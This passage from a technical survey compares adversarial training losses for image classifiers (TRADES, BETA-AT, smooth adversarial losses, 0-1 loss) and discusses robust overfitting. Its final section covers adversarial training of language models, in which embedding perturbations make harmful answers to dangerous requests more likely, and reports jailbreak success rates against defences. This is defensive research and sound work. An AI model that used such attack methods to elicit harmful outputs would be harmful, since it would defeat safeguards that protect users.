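|---|---|---|
| Robust cross-entropy (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

In TRADES, the weight 1/λ controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. With a ResNet-18, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised robust accuracy from 26.53% to 50.64%. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, TRADES and robust cross-entropy had almost the same robust accuracy, 96.07% and 96.01%.

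Most of a 9.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 depended on when training stopped. The gain had looked like strong evidence that robust cross-entropy was the wrong loss to minimise.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured the robust error throughout training. They cut the learning rate after 100 passes over the data. Just after this cut, the robust test error against ten-step PGD fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling.

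The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Adversary | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

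The lowest errors are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test images to pick the best point in training. A fair procedure would use separate validation images.

TRADES overfits too. Its published robust error of 43.4% came from a network saved soon after the first cut in step size. When Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment, TRADES had a robust error of 44.1% at its best and 50.6% at the end of training. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping did as well as early-stopped TRADES, with a robust error of 43.2%. The original comparison used early stopping for TRADES but not for the network trained on robust cross-entropy.

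Rice and colleagues then looked for a better remedy than early stopping. Reducing the step size more gradually only smoothed the rise in test error, and the best result was worse. Changing the size of the network did not remove the problem. Penalising large weights, masking out parts of images and blending pairs of images all helped somewhat, but none beat early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images gave lower robust errors than early stopping alone, and it did so only at some points in training, with results that varied widely from one pass to the next.

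### Does the attacker's objective cause the overfitting?

Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the surrogate. Their training method, BETA-AT, replaces PGD with the margin-based BETA attack. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested two checkpoints of each, the one that did best on held-out validation images and the last one. Each robust accuracy below is the lowest under any of their attacks. MART is another method that adds a penalty to adversarial training. The number after a method's name is the number of attack steps per update.

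| Training method | Clean accuracy, best / last | Robust accuracy, best / last |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.71% / 83.21% | 43.64% / 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.64% / 81.42% | 43.34% / 40.97% |
| MART, 10 | 78.80% / 77.20% | 44.81% / 41.12% |
| BETA-AT, 5 | 87.02% / 86.67% | 41.44% / 41.02% |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 85.37% / 85.30% | 44.32% / 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 82.11% / 81.72% | 45.27% / 45.25% |

PGD training lost 4.2 points of robust accuracy between its best and last checkpoints, while BETA-AT with ten steps lost 0.2. If both stop early, ten-step BETA-AT's advantage over PGD training shrinks to 0.7 points. With 20 steps, BETA-AT's advantage is 1.6 points, but its clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower than that of PGD training.

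The explanation Robey and colleagues offer has much weaker support than the result itself. BETA attacks each wrong class separately, so its ten steps require 90 gradients per image, while PGD's require ten. A fair test would give PGD the same amount of computation, or let it attack the margin without trying every class in turn. Without such a test, the benefit could come from a more thorough search. The table covers only one dataset and one architecture, and it doesn't show how much the results vary across repeated runs.

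The training curves that Rice and colleagues report point to a failure to generalise from training images to test images. Robust cross-entropy and robust error rose together on the test images while the robust loss on the training images fell. If the mismatch between cross-entropy and the 0-1 loss were the cause, one would expect robust cross-entropy on the test images to stay low while robust error rose. The mismatch also exists from the first training step, so by itself it does not explain why the damage comes late.

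An experiment with two classes could help test whether the choice of objective alone causes robust overfitting. With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin have the same worst-case inputs, so if robust overfitting still appeared, the choice of objective could not be its only cause.

### Smooth adversarial losses

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, start from a different bound. Let φ be a surrogate that never rises with the margin and is never steeper than ν. If the adversary lowers the margin from m(x, y) to its minimum over N(x), the loss can rise by at most ν times that fall:

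$$\max_{x' \in N(x)} \phi\big(m(x',y)\big) \;\le\; \phi\big(m(x,y)\big) + \nu\Big(m(x,y) - \min_{x' \in N(x)} m(x',y)\Big)$$

The right-hand side is a smooth adversarial loss, the sum of an ordinary loss at the unaltered input and a penalty proportional to the damage. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the adversary lowers a score of 0.2 to −0.1, the logistic loss with ν = 1 gives 0.598 + 0.3 = 0.898. The exact robust cross-entropy is 0.744, so the new loss is a looser upper bound. But its penalty keeps the same slope for confident predictions, where the slope of cross-entropy is close to zero.

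For K classes, the method uses the K − 1 differences between the true class's logit and each of the others. Writing Δ(x) for the list of these differences, Mao and colleagues train on

$$\ell(x,y) + \nu \max_{x' \in N(x)} \lVert \Delta(x') - \Delta(x) \rVert_2$$

where ℓ belongs to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. The double bars stand for the Euclidean length of the change. Like the TRADES penalty, this one also punishes changes that make the correct class more likely.

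Both papers prove H-consistency bounds, which here bound the excess robust error by the network's smooth loss, minus the lowest value of a robust loss built from the ρ-margin loss, plus the minimisability gap. Because the two losses differ, the bound might stay above zero even if a network minimised the smooth loss perfectly. Awasthi and colleagues argue that the minimisability gap vanishes in common cases, since large networks can reach 100% accuracy under attack when they train on the training and test images together.

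They also prove that TRADES has no such guarantee. On one robustly separable dataset, the linear classifier with the lowest TRADES loss does not have the lowest robust error, whatever the value of λ. The proof fixes the length of the weight vector at 1. If the weights could grow, this counterexample would disappear, as happened with robust cross-entropy.

The proofs do not quite cover the losses used in the experiments, so the measured gains have to be judged as empirical results. Mao and colleagues' proof requires ν to be at least √(K − 1)/ρ, which is 3 for ten classes when ρ = 1, but by default they trained with ν = 1. Awasthi and colleagues require only that ν be at least the steepest slope of φ, which is too weak when there are many classes. If nine logit differences each shrink by d, the sum of nine losses can rise by 9d times the slope, while the penalty rises by only 3νd. For cross-entropy,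 Mao and colleagues' main bound also multiplies the excess loss by ln 2 when it should divide by ln 2, because a misclassified example can have a loss as low as ln 2.

Awasthi and colleagues (PSAL) and Mao and colleagues (ADV-COMP-SUM) both compared their losses with TRADES on the same architectures, with perturbations of up to 8/255, and averaged three runs. All networks used early stopping and weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average from training. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

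| Dataset and network | TRADES | PSAL | ADV-COMP-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33% / 55.19% | 86.07% / 55.66% | 84.50% / 55.79% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21% / 56.70% | 86.71% / 57.13% | 85.59% / 57.41% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34% / 57.05% | 86.63% / 57.46% | 86.16% / 57.77% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56% / 29.93% | 62.25% / 30.63% | 63.10% / 31.05% |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03% / 57.84% | 94.31% / 58.08% | 93.98% / 58.13% |

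The new losses outperformed robust cross-entropy in every comparison, but by small margins. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points, which is more than the variation between runs. On SVHN it rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points, which is close to that variation. Clean accuracy improved more, by up to 2.5 points.

The gains also depend on the attack. With the largest CIFAR-10 network, ADV-COMP-SUM beat TRADES by 0.72 points under AutoAttack, but by 1.45 points under 40 steps of PGD on the margin, a weaker attack that overstates the benefit by a factor of two.

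Training time is another possible confounder. Awasthi and colleagues trained PSAL for 800 passes over the data and used an earlier paper's set-up for TRADES. Mao and colleagues say they followed that set-up exactly, and they trained for 400 passes, so PSAL may have had twice as much training as the TRADES networks. The comparison by Mao and colleagues does not have this problem, and its gains in robust accuracy are slightly larger.

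Neither paper trained a network on plain robust cross-entropy under the same conditions. Their tables include a WRN-34-20 from Rice and colleagues, trained with PGD and early stopping, which scored 53.42% under AutoAttack. A network of the same size trained with TRADES scored 56.70%, but the two training runs also differed in weight averaging, schedule and other settings, so we cannot attribute the whole 3.3-point gap to the loss.

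### Data and network size matter more than the loss

On CIFAR-10, model size seems to matter more than the choice of loss, though this rough comparison starts from a single architecture, WRN-28-10. Replacing TRADES with a smooth loss raised that model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.19% to at most 55.79%. Keeping TRADES but switching to the much larger WRN-70-16 raised accuracy to 57.05%.

Extra training images had a far larger effect than changing the loss. Robey and colleagues list a WRN-28-10 from 2021 with 63.44% accuracy under AutoAttack and another from 2023 with 67.31%. Both groups used TRADES and added images from generative models trained on the CIFAR-10 training set. The 2023 network scored 12 points higher than the TRADES network trained without generated images. Its training also differed in length and other details, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of data alone,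 but no change of loss has produced a gain close to that size.

The leading results of those years used familiar losses. The 2023 group's WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy and about 93% clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy to about 74% by choosing the network size and the number and quality of generated images to make the best use of compute. Their fitted trends level off near 90%, partly because people can no longer clearly recognize the original class in some attacked images. On ImageNet, the network with 57.70% robust accuracy at 4/255 was trained with ordinary adversarial training on cross-entropy, using a modern architecture and a well-chosen starting point.

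These results fit the pattern of robust overfitting. Networks can reach a very low robust loss on CIFAR-10's training images alone, and adding more images makes it harder to reach such a low loss by memorisation.

### Training on the 0-1 loss directly

A few researchers have tried to do without a surrogate. Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, trained a small network by trial and error instead of gradient descent. The network has one hidden layer, and each unit outputs only the sign of its input. The search runs as follows:

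1. Start from random weights and draw a large batch of training images.
2. Choose a unit and 128 of its weights at random, and try changing each weight by a fixed amount.
3. For each change, find the threshold that gives the fewest errors on the batch.
4. Make the best change, and keep it only if it reduces the number of errors on the whole training set.

The result depends on the starting weights, so Xue and colleagues ran the search 100 times and combined the 100 networks by vote. They compared this ensemble with two others of the same size, one of sigmoid networks trained on cross-entropy and one of binarised networks. Binarised networks also have sign units, but their weights are limited to two values and they are trained with approximate gradients. The task was to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart.

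In an attack that sees only the predicted labels, the smallest pixel change that fooled the 0-1 ensemble averaged 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.063 for the sigmoid ensemble. These averages cover four randomly chosen images, and on one of them the two ensembles barely differed. In a second test, the attacker trained a substitute network to imitate each ensemble and attacked the substitute. With changes of 0.125, four times the usual 8/255, the 0-1 ensemble still classified about 40% of images correctly, while the other two ensembles got almost none right.

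The binarised networks are a useful control because their failure suggests that sign units alone do not give this resistance. But the experiment does not show that the 0-1 loss makes networks robust. None of the attacks used the network's internal structure, although a test-time adversary could. The substitute was a sigmoid network trained on cross-entropy, so its adversarial examples may work best against the sigmoid ensemble. The direct comparison of smallest changes uses only a handful of images.

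Xue and colleagues also minimised the *ordinary* 0-1 loss without adversarial training, though they added random noise to the images in some runs. *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* (2020) came closer to minimising the robust 0-1 loss directly by applying adversarial training to a linear 0-1 model. This made the model more robust on MNIST and the paper's other datasets without lowering its clean accuracy. But the paper tested its models with substitute attacks, and results from a linear model are weak evidence about deep networks. *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks on 01 loss sign activation* (2024) applied the same search to text classifiers, again using attacks that have no access to the network's internals.

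The smooth version of the 0-1 loss, 1 − p_y, has a gradient, and Mao and colleagues tested it in training without an adversary. They trained ResNet-34 networks on several losses and chose the best starting step size for each. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.35% with 1 − p_y and 92.59% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 8.99% and 70.93%, respectively. An untrained network gives each of 100 classes a probability of about 0.01, so the gradient of 1 − p_y starts about one hundredth as large as that of cross-entropy.

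### Adversarial training of language models

A language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability it assigns to a whole response is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens, so the cross-entropy of the response is the sum of the cross-entropies of the tokens. The attacker wants the model to answer a dangerous request that it should refuse.

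Searching over changes to the wording of a request is slow. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, instead perturb the request's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. Each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The attack looks for a small perturbation δ that makes h more likely. The trainer then lowers

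$$-\ln p(r \mid x + \delta) \;+\; \ln p(h \mid x + \delta)$$

together with an ordinary loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful. The perturbation therefore raises the second term directly and affects the first only indirectly. Training lowers both, making the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. A second version replaces these terms with a loss from preference training, which compares the probabilities of the two responses.

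Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Attacks that rewrite the request or add text to it succeeded much less often after training, even though training had used only perturbed embeddings.

To bound the error rate, a loss would need to cover every bad outcome. If the model samples its response, the probability that it writes anything other than the refusal r is 1 − p(r), which is at most the refusal's cross-entropy, −ln p(r). The exact maximum of this cross-entropy over all allowed perturbations would therefore bound the probability of a harmful answer. But the attack searches for the perturbation that most favours h, and it may not find it. Real attackers can also add whole sentences, which small perturbations of the original embeddings cannot represent.

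The bound would usually be useless anyway, because a refusal can take many forms. If a model gives each of a refusal's 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole refusal has a probability of only 0.005 and a cross-entropy of 5.3, even if nearly all the other likely responses are also refusals. The term for h has the opposite weakness, because making one harmful answer unlikely does not limit the total probability of all the others.

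Researchers measure robustness in language models by attacking them. In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány and colleagues combined perturbed embeddings with reworded requests during training. They counted the defence as failing on a request if any of several attacks succeeded, much as AutoAttack does for images. By this measure, fewer than 20% of requests led to harmful answers, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. Other attacks could still succeed on some of the remaining requests.
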